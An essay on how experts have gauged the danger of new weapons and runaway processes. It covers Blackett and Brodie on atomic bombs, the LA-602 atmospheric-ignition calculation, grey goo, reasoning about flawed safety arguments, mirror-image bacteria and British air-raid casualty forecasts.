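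The Allies had dropped 1.3 million tons of bombs on Germany, yet German war production kept rising until the summer of 1944. Blackett concluded that the bombing had not been decisive. About 400 improved atomic bombs, each equivalent to about 3,250 tons of ordinary bombs, would have done the same material damage. Because the Soviet Union was much larger than Germany, he thought a decisive result in a war between it and America would take thousands of atomic bombs.

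According to The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), he concluded from this that atomic bombs did not need drastically new political treatment, since they were not an altogether different kind of weapon. That argument supported the Soviet Union's refusal of an American plan for international control, which required foreign inspectors.

Volta Torrey, a magazine editor who had helped write the bombing reports Blackett relied on, thought Blackett had misused them. In Torrey's view, Blackett counted all the bombs the Allies dropped on Germany, including those they wasted, when he should have counted only the bombs they needed. Ten plants made 80 per cent of Germany's aviation fuel, and the Allies did not attack such plants until May 1944. The German air force used 195,000 tons of fuel that month and 41,000 tons in November.

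In *Letter on Blackett's Book*, Torrey also questioned Blackett's scaling up of the number of bombs from Germany to Russia by the size of the country. Blackett needed to show that the Soviet economy had many independent parts, and he offered no evidence of that. Torrey compared the problem to killing an elephant, which is many times the size of a mouse but has only one heart and can be killed by a single bullet. He contrasted Blackett with William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter, who had counted forty Soviet cities of more than 200,000 people, assigned a bomb to each and added ten for the largest cities and the oil fields.

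Laurence put the number of bombs needed at fifty, and Blackett put it in the thousands. In July 1946, Tizard's committee had estimated that several hundred would make the Soviet Union collapse and that 30 to 120 would be enough for Britain. All these forecasts were conditional, and no war has tested them.

Lord Cherwell, who as Frederick Lindemann had briefed Churchill for his reassuring letter in 1939, now argued that Blackett was underestimating the bomb. The Levin Chronicle's *The Atomic Bomb in War* (1948) summarises his reply. He pointed out that Blackett had considered only a bomb bursting a quarter of a mile up, as at Hiroshima. One that exploded on the ground would throw up radioactive dust, which might keep repair crews away for months. The fallout from the Castle Bravo test in 1954 showed that he was right to worry. Cherwell also objected that ordinary bombing took years, while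 atomic bombs could strike the whole country at once. A country under ordinary attack has time to repair its factories between raids.

The Spectator's reviewer thought the word "decisive" had misled everybody, because no weapon by itself had ever enabled one great power to conquer another. But he doubted that the Allies would have dared to land in Normandy if they had known that the Germans had two or three atomic bombs, since the whole invasion depended on one small area for its supplies.

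According to The Spectator (1956), Blackett by then thought a global war was very unlikely because each side was too afraid of the other's retaliation. An American had published much the same idea ten years earlier.

### Brodie's answer

Bernard Brodie, a young naval theorist at Yale, turned from sea power to the atomic bomb within days of Hiroshima, and in 1946 he edited *The Absolute Weapon*. Officers of the US Army Air Forces had been telling the press that two days of routine bombing could have destroyed the city just as well. Brodie agreed, and he also accepted that damage increases less than proportionally with a bomb's yield. But he thought a conventional attack would have taken at least 500 bombers, and that if each of them carried an atomic bomb, they could destroy 500 cities like Hiroshima in the same time.

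Brodie's argument about defence was better still. Cities survive ordinary bombing because the defenders shoot down some of the attackers and the city absorbs the rest, but the same defence would be useless against atomic bombs. In the summer of 1944, some 2,300 German flying bombs hit London in eighty days without stopping the city from working. On the defenders' best day, 28 August, they shot down 97 of the 101 flying bombs that approached England, a success rate of 96 per cent, and four reached London. If those four had been atomic bombs, Brodie wrote, the survivors would not have thought the record a good one.

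Brodie's essay became famous for its conclusion that the chief purpose of armed forces had until then been to win wars, but from then on had to be to avert them. Air Force Magazine reprints the passage.

Hydrogen bombs strengthened Brodie's argument about defence. He had estimated that it would take ten Nagasaki-type bombs to destroy New York, which covered 365 square miles. The hydrogen bomb tested in Castle Bravo had a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Because the area destroyed grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, a bomb of that size would wreck a hundred times the area that the Hiroshima bomb did, or more than 400 square miles. A defence that let through one aircraft could therefore lose the largest city in the country.

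The two-thirds rule also leaves out heat and nuclear radiation. The flash spreads out in all directions, so its strength falls with the square of the distance, and the area where it can start fires grows in proportion to the yield. A thousandfold increase in yield could therefore multiply that area by as much as a thousand, though haze, the horizon and the slower flash of a large bomb reduce the effect. Nuclear radiation, which ordinary bombs do not produce, made many people at Hiroshima and Nagasaki ill one to four weeks later, even though they had escaped severe burns.

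### Energy per kilogram and per dollar

AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, has compared atomic bombs with earlier explosives in two ways. The first is energy per kilogram, which rose a little more than threefold in the roughly 1,100 years from gunpowder to the best chemical explosive of 1942. The Nagasaki bomb released some 2,500 times as much energy per kilogram as the best chemical explosive. That gain equals between six and seven more increases of the earlier size, which would have taken about seven thousand years at the old rate, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. Other estimates of the earlier trend still give more than three thousand years. These estimates slightly understate the jump, because the nuclear figure includes the weight of the whole bomb, while the chemical figures count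 only the explosive.

New technologies often start out feeble and improve gradually. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, argues that this could hardly have happened with atomic bombs, because uranium below the critical mass does not explode. A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, and that the United States later built one, the Davy Crockett, with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. But the Davy Crockett still released far more energy per kilogram than TNT, so the increase in energy per kilogram would have been large even if the first bomb had been small.

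The second measure is energy per dollar, on which AI Impacts found no clear gain by 1946. The United States had made nine bombs by the end of that summer's tests. Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project by their combined yield gives $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. Counting only the cost of making one more bomb, excluding development, gives $16,800. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton.

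The evidence for these prices is weak. The price of TNT comes from a congressional hearing around the end of the First World War, and it covers only the explosive, not the bomb casing, fuse, aircraft or crew. The price of an extra atomic bomb comes from an anecdote. Just before take-off for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what his bomb had cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million.

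Grace guesses that the costs roughly matched because the American government was willing to pay extra during the war to have the bomb sooner, and could keep doing so until the bomb was no better value than older weapons.

Energy per dollar overstates the atomic bomb's cost-effectiveness for wrecking a city, because one large explosion does less damage per ton of TNT equivalent than many small ones. A bomb with the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT wrecks about as much as 740 one-ton bombs. If it costs $335 million, Sweeney's figure in 2014 dollars, that is about $450,000 for the damage one ton of TNT would do, more than forty times the price of the TNT.

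| Measure | Atomic bomb compared with TNT |
|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram, 1945 | 4,500 times as much |
| Area wrecked by blast, Hiroshima bomb against a one-ton bomb | About 600 times as much |
| Bombers needed at Hiroshima | 1 instead of about 220 |
| Energy per dollar, 1946, without development costs | About 0.6 times as much |
| Energy per dollar, 1946, with development costs | About 0.1 times as much |
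| Area wrecked by blast per dollar, 1946, without development costs | About 0.02 times as much |

The explosive energy of atomic weapons later became much cheaper. In 2013 the US government planned to spend about $60 billion on 3,000 weapons. If each yields 50,000 tons, that is $400 per ton, although AI Impacts warns that some of these weapons may be refurbished old ones. Measured by the area its blast wrecks, such a weapon costs about $15,000 for each ton of TNT needed to do the same damage, which is still slightly more than the TNT would cost. Governments bought nuclear weapons because a few aircraft or missiles could deliver them in an hour, not because they were a cheap way to knock down buildings.

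### Weapons that nobody has built

Writers on molecular nanotechnology argued that it would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In "Engines of Destruction", a chapter of his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that devastating the earth with bombs would take masses of special hardware and rare isotopes, but self-copying machines could do it starting from a single speck of ordinary elements. He also thought that a government could use such machines to infiltrate and rule a territory, which bombs cannot do.

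David Jeremiah, a retired admiral and former vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a nanotechnology conference in 1995 that the military uses of molecular manufacturing had even greater potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power. At another conference two years later, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because neither side can quickly build enough weapons to disarm the other. But a country whose factories could copy themselves might multiply its arsenal so fast that a small lead became overwhelming. Its rival would have a reason to attack before the lead grew, and Gubrud doubted that two countries armed in this way could keep the peace.

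Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried more about individuals. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, he pointed out that nuclear weapons require rare materials, large plants and closely guarded information. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need none of these, so a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous harm.

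By weight, a molecular machine would be a far weaker weapon than an atomic bomb, because it would run on chemical energy. All these comparisons depend on its ability to copy itself. They also compare a weapon that works as its designers imagine with one whose faults are known. The atomic bomb's price, weight and critical mass were known, and its supporters had to admit how much of its energy went into the air above the city, but nobody knows what an assembler would cost, how often it would break down or what could stop it. Joy's point about knowledge assumes that somebody has already built an assembler, which is the hardest part, since a design is of little use to a small group without one.

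Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey put numbers on the comparison. The organisers asked for the chance that each danger would cause a given number of deaths before 2100, and published the median answers:

| Deaths before 2100 | From molecular nanotechnology weapons | From nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| At least one million | 25% | 30% |
| At least one billion | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone | 5% | 1% |

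People usually quote the last line, which makes nanotechnology look five times as dangerous as nuclear war, but on the first line nuclear war looks slightly more dangerous. The participants also gave all wars together a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction, less than they gave nanotechnology weapons alone. This is another reason not to rely on the exact figures, although the answers don't strictly contradict each other, because terrorists might use such weapons and medians of separate answers need not add up.

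### What can be scored without a device

Drexler, Jeremiah and Gubrud forecast what would happen if somebody built the machines, so nobody can judge their forecasts yet. Joy also thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not come by 2020. That counts against his timing, but not against his view of how dangerous assemblers would be.

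The Oxford figures already include the chance that nobody builds the weapons, so they can in principle be scored in 2100. But scoring the extinction forecast will provide very little information. If people are still alive then, their survival will favour a forecast of 1 per cent over one of 5 per cent by only 99 to 95, and if everyone is dead, nobody will be left to score it. The forecasts of a million deaths are a better test because there would be survivors to check them.

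The years since 2008 provide a little evidence. Eighteen of the 92 years to 2100 have passed safely. A participant who had spread the 5 per cent evenly over those 92 years should now put the chance for the rest of the century at about 4 per cent, and one who had expected half of the danger to fall before 2026 should put it at about 2.6 per cent.

### One measure of danger

De Seversky judged the new weapon by its effect on concrete buildings, Blackett by tons of explosive, Drexler by the raw materials needed and Joy by the number of people needed. Each chose a measure that made the weapon look as weak or as strong as he believed it was, then drew a conclusion about danger in general.

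Which measure matters depends on what is scarce, and that can change quickly. In the summer of 1946 the United States had thousands of bombers but had made only nine atomic bombs. If each equaled 2,000 tons of ordinary bombs, the nine together equaled 18,000 tons, less than the B-29s had dropped on Japan in two weeks of July 1945. It was then reasonable to argue that atomic bombs added little to American striking power. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, and by 1960 it had more than 18,000, many of them hydrogen bombs. Blackett had estimated, as reassurance, that a decisive attack on Russia would take thousands of bombs, but the United States had that many within a few years of his book.

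## Could the process run away? Igniting the atmosphere and grey goo

Blackett, Brodie and the others who compared atomic bombs with ordinary ones assumed that each explosion would stop. Three years before Hiroshima, the physicists planning the bomb had to ask whether it would. If the bomb's heat set off nuclear reactions in the air, and those reactions heated more air, one bomb could kill everything on earth. In 1986 Drexler raised a similar fear, which became known as grey goo, about molecular machines that copy themselves. Scientists answered both fears with bounding calculations, meant to show that a process cannot exceed a stated limit.

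### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942 a handful of theorists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to study how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller was already thinking about a larger weapon, in which a fission bomb would ignite a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He asked whether a bomb that could ignite deuterium could also ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can form other nuclei and release energy.

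Oppenheimer called igniting the atmosphere a terrible possibility and took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who had worked out how the sun burns hydrogen, calculated how often nitrogen nuclei would overcome their electrical repulsion and react. In a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding it "incredibly unlikely". Bethe thought that Teller was quickly convinced, and Oppenheimer too once he got back.

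Bethe was even more dismissive in 1982, when he said "I didn't believe it from the first minute". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes the remark and adds that Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. In a later article, Horgan's (2023) *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, the historian Alex Wellerstein says he suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and played down how much work and worry it had caused. Teller did put another physicist, Emil Konopinski, to work on the problem at Los Alamos, which suggests that Bethe's first answer had not satisfied everyone.

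At the Trinity test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the air would catch fire. Bethe, who took this as a joke to relieve the tension, worried instead that the bomb would fail, because he had helped design the part that started the chain reaction.

### Energy gained and energy lost

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full calculation in 1946, a year after Trinity, in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nuclear burning can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses energy. So the three physicists calculated and compared both rates at each temperature.

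The reaction gains energy when two nitrogen nuclei fuse and break up into fragments, which fly apart with up to 17.7 million electronvolts. The fragments hit other nuclei and keep them hot. But the nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them, and fast electrons emit X-rays when a nucleus deflects them. Air lets most of these X-rays through, so their energy leaves the hot region instead of sustaining the reaction.

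Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the authors chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 million electronvolts. In one version of the calculation, they also assumed a cross section of 2 barns at every energy, as though electrical repulsion never kept nuclei apart and any two that touched would fuse.

They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. It stayed above 1 at every temperature, so the burning would die out. But it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a temperature a little above 10 million electronvolts, or some 116 billion degrees, where the air would still lose 60 per cent more energy than it gained. They found even this figure disquieting because they were unsure of the quantities used to calculate it.

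No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The fragments travel some distance before sharing out their energy, so the hot region would have to be large to retain it. The paper's example is a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 million electronvolts, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 million electronvolts, so the nuclei alone would need 6 × 10³⁸ electronvolts. Supplying that much energy would take the complete splitting of about 1,200 tons of uranium, and the Hiroshima bomb split less than a kilogram. In a much larger region, X-rays would also carry off more energy by colliding with hot electrons on their way out, an effect whose discovery had won Arthur Compton a Nobel Prize.

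"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. It also warned that even if the burning stopped after a few hundred metres, it might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

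### Bethe's comparison with the stars

While LA-602 was secret, Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. A bomb has to heat its own casing and machinery as well as the air, so he estimated that the surrounding air would reach only about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in the sun, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon would take several million years to use up the carbon, which is about a hundred trillion times too slow for an explosion. Nuclear reactions are also much rarer at lower temperatures, such as those in the air around a bomb.

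Readers had asked him why stars burn if air cannot. He explained that radiation takes a very long time to escape a star, so the star stays hot while its fuel burns slowly. A small region of hot air or water loses its heat at once.

Bethe also thought he was relying on tested physics, because the nuclei around a bomb move with less energy than those physicists used in their laboratories. The main danger was an undiscovered resonance, a narrow range of energies in which a reaction becomes far more likely. Even when he assumed the strongest possible resonance, his result fell short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten.

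The safety factor of 1.6 applies to air more than 100,000 times hotter than the million degrees Bethe estimated for the air around a real bomb. At a million degrees the margin was enormous, so quoting the 1.6 without its temperature makes it sound as if the bomb came close to igniting the atmosphere.

Physicists did the further work that LA-602 had called for. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had a group under Gregory Breit redo the calculation from first principles. According to Wellerstein, the group found some better methods and reached essentially the same conclusion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse, without telling the experimenters the purpose. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

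In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the ocean would take twenty times as much deuterium as seawater contains and a bomb of 200 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one in 1961, yielded 50 megatons, one four-millionth of that.

LA-602 left out one reaction that does occur, in which neutrons from a bomb turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. It cannot run away, because each reaction uses up a neutron without releasing another. But weapons tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s, and the carbon entered plants and people.

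### Three in a million

Many accounts of Trinity put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959 for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement. In a passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chances had proved to be "more than approximately three in one million". By her account, the calculated figure was "slightly less", and the project continued.

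In Buck's account, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in the *Bulletin* as the probability the scientists had calculated. Bethe replied that there had never been such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Horgan gives her figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and seems to be a slip.

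There are other reasons to distrust the number. According to Nautilus, many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe believed that Compton never saw the calculations. LA-602 could not have supplied a probability, because its safety factor compares two flows of energy. Converting that factor into a chance of disaster would have required an estimate of how likely the paper's assumptions were to be wrong, and by how much.

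Compton may still have named a limit. Bethe knew what the theorists had calculated, but he was not present when Compton talked to Buck, or to Oppenheimer by the lake. Bethe's language had also become firmer by 1975, when he had thirty years of calculations, measurements and tests to draw on. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", and in his 1946 article he said that any improved bomb would need a detailed check before its first test.

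The reason to reject Buck's number is the physics, since the tests provide very little evidence about it. Governments have exploded more than 500 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If each had carried an independent three-in-a-million chance of igniting it, the chance of 500 tests passing without ignition would still have been about 99.85 per cent.

### Thirty-six doublings

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a self-copying machine of about a billion atoms floating in a bottle of chemicals. It places a million atoms a second, so it finishes a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. Each copy then copies itself too, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are about 69 billion. If made of carbon, they would weigh about a milligram in total. But Drexler calculated that in less than two days they would outweigh the earth, if the chemicals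 did not run out long before then.

He was explaining how assemblers could make things cheaply. Later in the book he warned that tough machines able to live on almost anything could out-compete bacteria, spread on the wind like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days.

Bacteria can double about as fast as Drexler's machine, but in billions of years they have not consumed the earth, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. An artificial machine might be made of something no organism can digest, but it would still need material and energy.

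The first difficulty is reaching the material. In a growing heap of machines, only those near the surface touch new material. If the surface advances at a steady speed, the heap's volume grows with the cube of time, which is far slower than doubling every 1,000 seconds. Machines that drift apart on the wind avoid this problem, but they need usable material where they land.

Self-replicating machines also need the right elements. Living things contain plenty of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, but hardly any titanium. A machine with titanium parts would run out of titanium while nearly all the carbon was still there. A machine built only from common elements would escape this limit.

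The machines would need energy too. In a 2000 paper, Robert Freitas, of the nanofactory project, assumed that they would use about 100 million joules for every kilogram they converted. Dry plant matter releases less than 20 million joules per kilogram when it burns. On those figures, a machine would have to burn more than five kilograms of plant matter for each kilogram it turned into copies, unless it could run on sunlight. That would limit the number of machines, but they would still consume the plants.

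### Freitas's limit on waste heat

Freitas was most interested in the heat the machines would give off. Converting all living matter, about a trillion tons when dry, would release 10²³ joules, or 100 million joules per kilogram. Freitas calculated that machines working slowly enough to warm the earth by only about 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish. Their average heat output over that time would be nearly two million billion watts, about a hundred times the power humanity uses.

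Machines that worked faster would give off more heat and be easier to spot. Freitas examined several kinds of outbreak and concluded that people who kept watch would detect each one early enough to fight it. He recommended watching the earth's surface continuously with infrared satellites and researching defences in advance.

This is much weaker reassurance than LA-602 offered. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued that the burning would go out by itself, whereas Freitas argued only that the machines could not eat everything both quickly and unnoticed. Machines that took two months instead of 20 would give off ten times as much heat, so everyone would know about them, but people might still be unable to stop them. The machines could also do terrible harm without eating everything. Freitas himself considered machines that multiply in the air and block out the sunlight.

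His figure of 100 million joules is also a guess about machines that do not exist. If a better design used a tenth of the energy, the machines could finish in two months with no more warming than in his 20-month case. Physicists at Los Alamos also had to guess how readily nitrogen fuses, but because nitrogen exists, physicists at Oak Ridge were able to measure this within a few years.

### Factories that cannot escape

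In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody needed to build such machines, because manufacturing could grow exponentially without machines that operate independently. A factory the size of a desktop appliance could make the parts for a second factory, but its machinery would be bolted down and would stop without a supply of purified chemicals and power. A machine that could move about, find and process raw materials in the wild, and copy itself would be much harder to design and worse at making products.

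Phoenix and Drexler thought governments should ban free-living self-copying machines, and that weapons made in ordinary molecular factories were the more serious danger. Drexler said that year that he regretted using the term "grey goo".

The argument answers the fear of an accident well, since a laboratory is unlikely to build by mistake something that is very difficult to build on purpose. It is weaker against the fear that somebody will cause an outbreak deliberately. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that advanced nanotechnology could make such a device, and relied on the difficulty of building one and the lack of a motive to do so.

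The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported on nanotechnology to the British government in the same year. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-copying nanoscale machines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or companies in developing them. They thought regulators had more pressing concerns, such as whether tiny manufactured particles are toxic. They did not need to settle how fast such a machine could spread, because they were judging whether anyone would build one, and so far they have been right.

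### When the reassuring calculation may be wrong

Freitas's conclusion and Bethe's are only as good as the arguments behind them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster is really the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability has a second part:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | unsound) × P(unsound)

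The upright line means "given that the argument is".

Suppose that a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks careful, so a reader thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the reader still considers the catastrophe unlikely and puts its chance at one in a thousand. The first part of the formula comes to just under one in a billion. The second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

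More than one argument in a thousand may be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite the reaction that the designers of Castle Bravo left out of their calculations.

Allowing for a flaw in the argument makes a large difference only when the calculated risk is tiny. If the report had put the risk at 10 per cent, it would hardly change the figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider would make a black hole that destroyed the earth. Nobody can be anywhere near that confident in an argument, so the chance of a mistake matters far more than the calculated risk.

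An earlier safety argument about colliders turned out to have a gap. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far higher than two in a billion.

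Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Nobody survives on a destroyed planet to observe it, so all observers will find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. After they corrected for this, their upper limit on the risk was still very low, at less than one in a trillion per year.

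That case shows how much the result depends on the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. The example above used one in a thousand, but a reader who chose one in a billion would agree with the safety report. The formula does not settle the disagreement, but people who use it have to state how likely they think the disaster would be if the experts had made a mistake.

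Ord and colleagues also address the possible objection that the formula could be used to forbid anything, since nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil is safe. They answer that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it. They apply the formula to their own paper too. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

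A second argument reduces the risk if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Steven Giddings and Mangano gave several reasons in 2008 not to fear black holes from the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Such black holes should evaporate at once. Cosmic rays should also have been making them for billions of years. If they did not evaporate, any that could swallow the earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense stars that astronomers still observe. That observation would hold even if the theory of evaporation were wrong.

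The argument that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere had some of this strength. Breit's group checked the theory, the Oak Ridge experiments replaced its most important guess, and Bethe could cite the stars as evidence, although he admitted that their internal temperatures were partly theoretical. The argument also had a large margin for error. A mistake as large as the one at Castle Bravo would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6, but not the many powers of ten that Bethe had to spare at the temperatures a bomb produces.

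### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024 a large group of scientists warned about a self-copying danger much closer to ordinary biology. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each. Some laboratories had hoped eventually to build a bacterium from the opposite forms. The group, which included people who had worked towards that goal, asked everyone not to build such a bacterium.

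Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might detect a mirror-image bacterium too late to fight it off. The viruses and microbes that attack ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. If so, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Nobody has made one, and the group thought doing so would take at least a decade.

As with grey goo, the danger from a mirror-image bacterium depends largely on whether it could find enough food. Most of the sugars and proteins in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, so some scientists doubt that it could grow fast enough to be dangerous. But some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and a bacterium that lived on sunlight would need little besides those.

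In 2025 and 2026 scientists, research funders and government advisers discussed what to do. They broadly supported not making the bacterium but agreed less about which earlier steps to restrict, because individual mirror-image molecules are harmless and may be useful as drugs. Researchers can also use those molecules to test parts of the forecast, such as how an immune system responds to mirror-image proteins, without building anything that can copy itself.

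## How many would die? Air raids and nuclear winter

A process that cannot run away can still kill many people. The number of deaths depends on the weapon's power, but also on where it lands, how crowded the place is and what people there have done to protect themselves. British officials in the 1930s knew how much energy a ton of high explosive contained, but expected each ton to kill about four times as many people as it did.

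### Fifty casualties per ton

The planners multiplied the tons of bombs the Germans might drop each day by the number of days and by the casualties each ton would cause. Richard Titmuss traces the numbers in *The Expected Attack*, the opening chapter of his official history of Britain's wartime social policy. The tonnage estimates kept rising. In 1922 Lord Balfour warned that an enemy could drop 75 tons a day on London. The Air Staff expected up to 150 tons a day in 1934 and 644 in 1937. In 1937 it also thought the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours. For the 644-ton estimate, it assumed that Germany had 1,710 bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day and that a third of them would attack France, then subtracted losses to bad weather, breakdowns and British defences.

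The Air Staff's casualty ratio, by contrast, stayed at fifty per ton of bombs from 1924, with a third of the casualties expected to die. During the First World War the Germans had dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 16 casualties per ton, but London was more crowded than the rest of the country. Sixteen night raids there had caused about 52 casualties per ton, and two day raids 121. In the worst raid, on 13 June 1917, twenty bombers killed 162 people and injured 432, according to the British government history blog's *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015).

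In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning, assumed that sixty days of bombing might kill 600,000 people, an average of 10,000 a day, and injure 1.2 million. These totals match an attack of 600 tons a day that causes 50 casualties per ton, a third of them fatal. The Home Office expected mass burials, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

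Titmuss challenges the ratio in his second chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. The London night raids had caused 1,088 casualties, but British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of them and a rush to a shelter caused another 28. The Air Staff also assumed that the Germans had dropped 21 tons, while the official history of the air war gives about 24½. These corrections reduce the ratio from 52 casualties per ton to 38. Even that figure depends heavily on luck, because two raids had caused more than 40 per cent of the casualties. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of fifty casualties per ton had come from.

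Late in 1938 the Home Office raised the ratio to 72 casualties per ton of bombs, because 42 tons had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March, during the Spanish civil war. About six months later it received figures for nearly the whole war, which showed that 730 tons had fallen on the city and caused 17 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the ministries concerned ever saw these figures.

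### What the raids did

The German air force first attacked London in strength in September 1940. That month, bombs killed about 6,700 people across the country, fewer than the planners had expected in a single day. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss puts the civilian dead for the entire war at about 60,000, and his appendix gives 62,464.

| | Forecast of 1937 | Whole war |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 60 days | More than five years |
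| Bombs dropped | About 36,000 tons, if 600 a day | About 71,000 tons |
| Killed per ton | About 17 | A little under 1 |
| Killed | 600,000 | About 60,000 |

The Germans dropped twice the tonnage forecast and killed a tenth as many people, so the main mistake was the estimate of deaths per ton, which was about twenty times too high. In night raids on large cities, a ton of high explosive killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, which explains a factor of nearly four. Most of the remaining factor of five probably comes from bombs that missed the crowded districts. In the London region in early 1941, a ton caused about twenty casualties in areas with more than forty people per acre, and fewer than three in areas with fewer than five people per acre.

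The planners also overestimated the tonnage of bombs Germany would drop. They expected about 10,000 tons to fall on London in the first fortnight, more than piloted aircraft dropped on it during the whole war. The most the Germans ever claimed to have dropped in one day was 1,184 tons, about a third of the feared 3,500, although by then they were flying from captured airfields much closer to London than the bases in Germany the planners had assumed.

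Shelters and evacuation saved lives, so the forecast was partly a self-defeating warning, one that proves false because people act on it. But they cannot explain most of the error. The corrected ratio from 1917 and 1918 was 38 casualties per ton, and the cities suffered 15 to 20, so protection can account for a factor of about two at most, unless bombs had become deadlier. The first official evacuation also moved only 45 per cent of the expected number, according to a review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator. Moving even a few miles did help, since the casualty rate in outer boroughs such as Hampstead was about a third of the rate in central ones.

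The planners had a duty to consider the worst case, and an upper limit is not wrong just because the outcome falls below it. But the civil departments came to treat fifty casualties per ton as a fact, which led them to prepare for too many casualties and too little homelessness. The bombs drove thirty-five civilians from their homes for every one they killed, and the scale of homelessness surprised the authorities. Damage to houses per ton was also greater than forecast. Psychiatrists had predicted three mental casualties for every physical one, but The Spectator's reviewer wrote that their consulting rooms were deserted during the raids.

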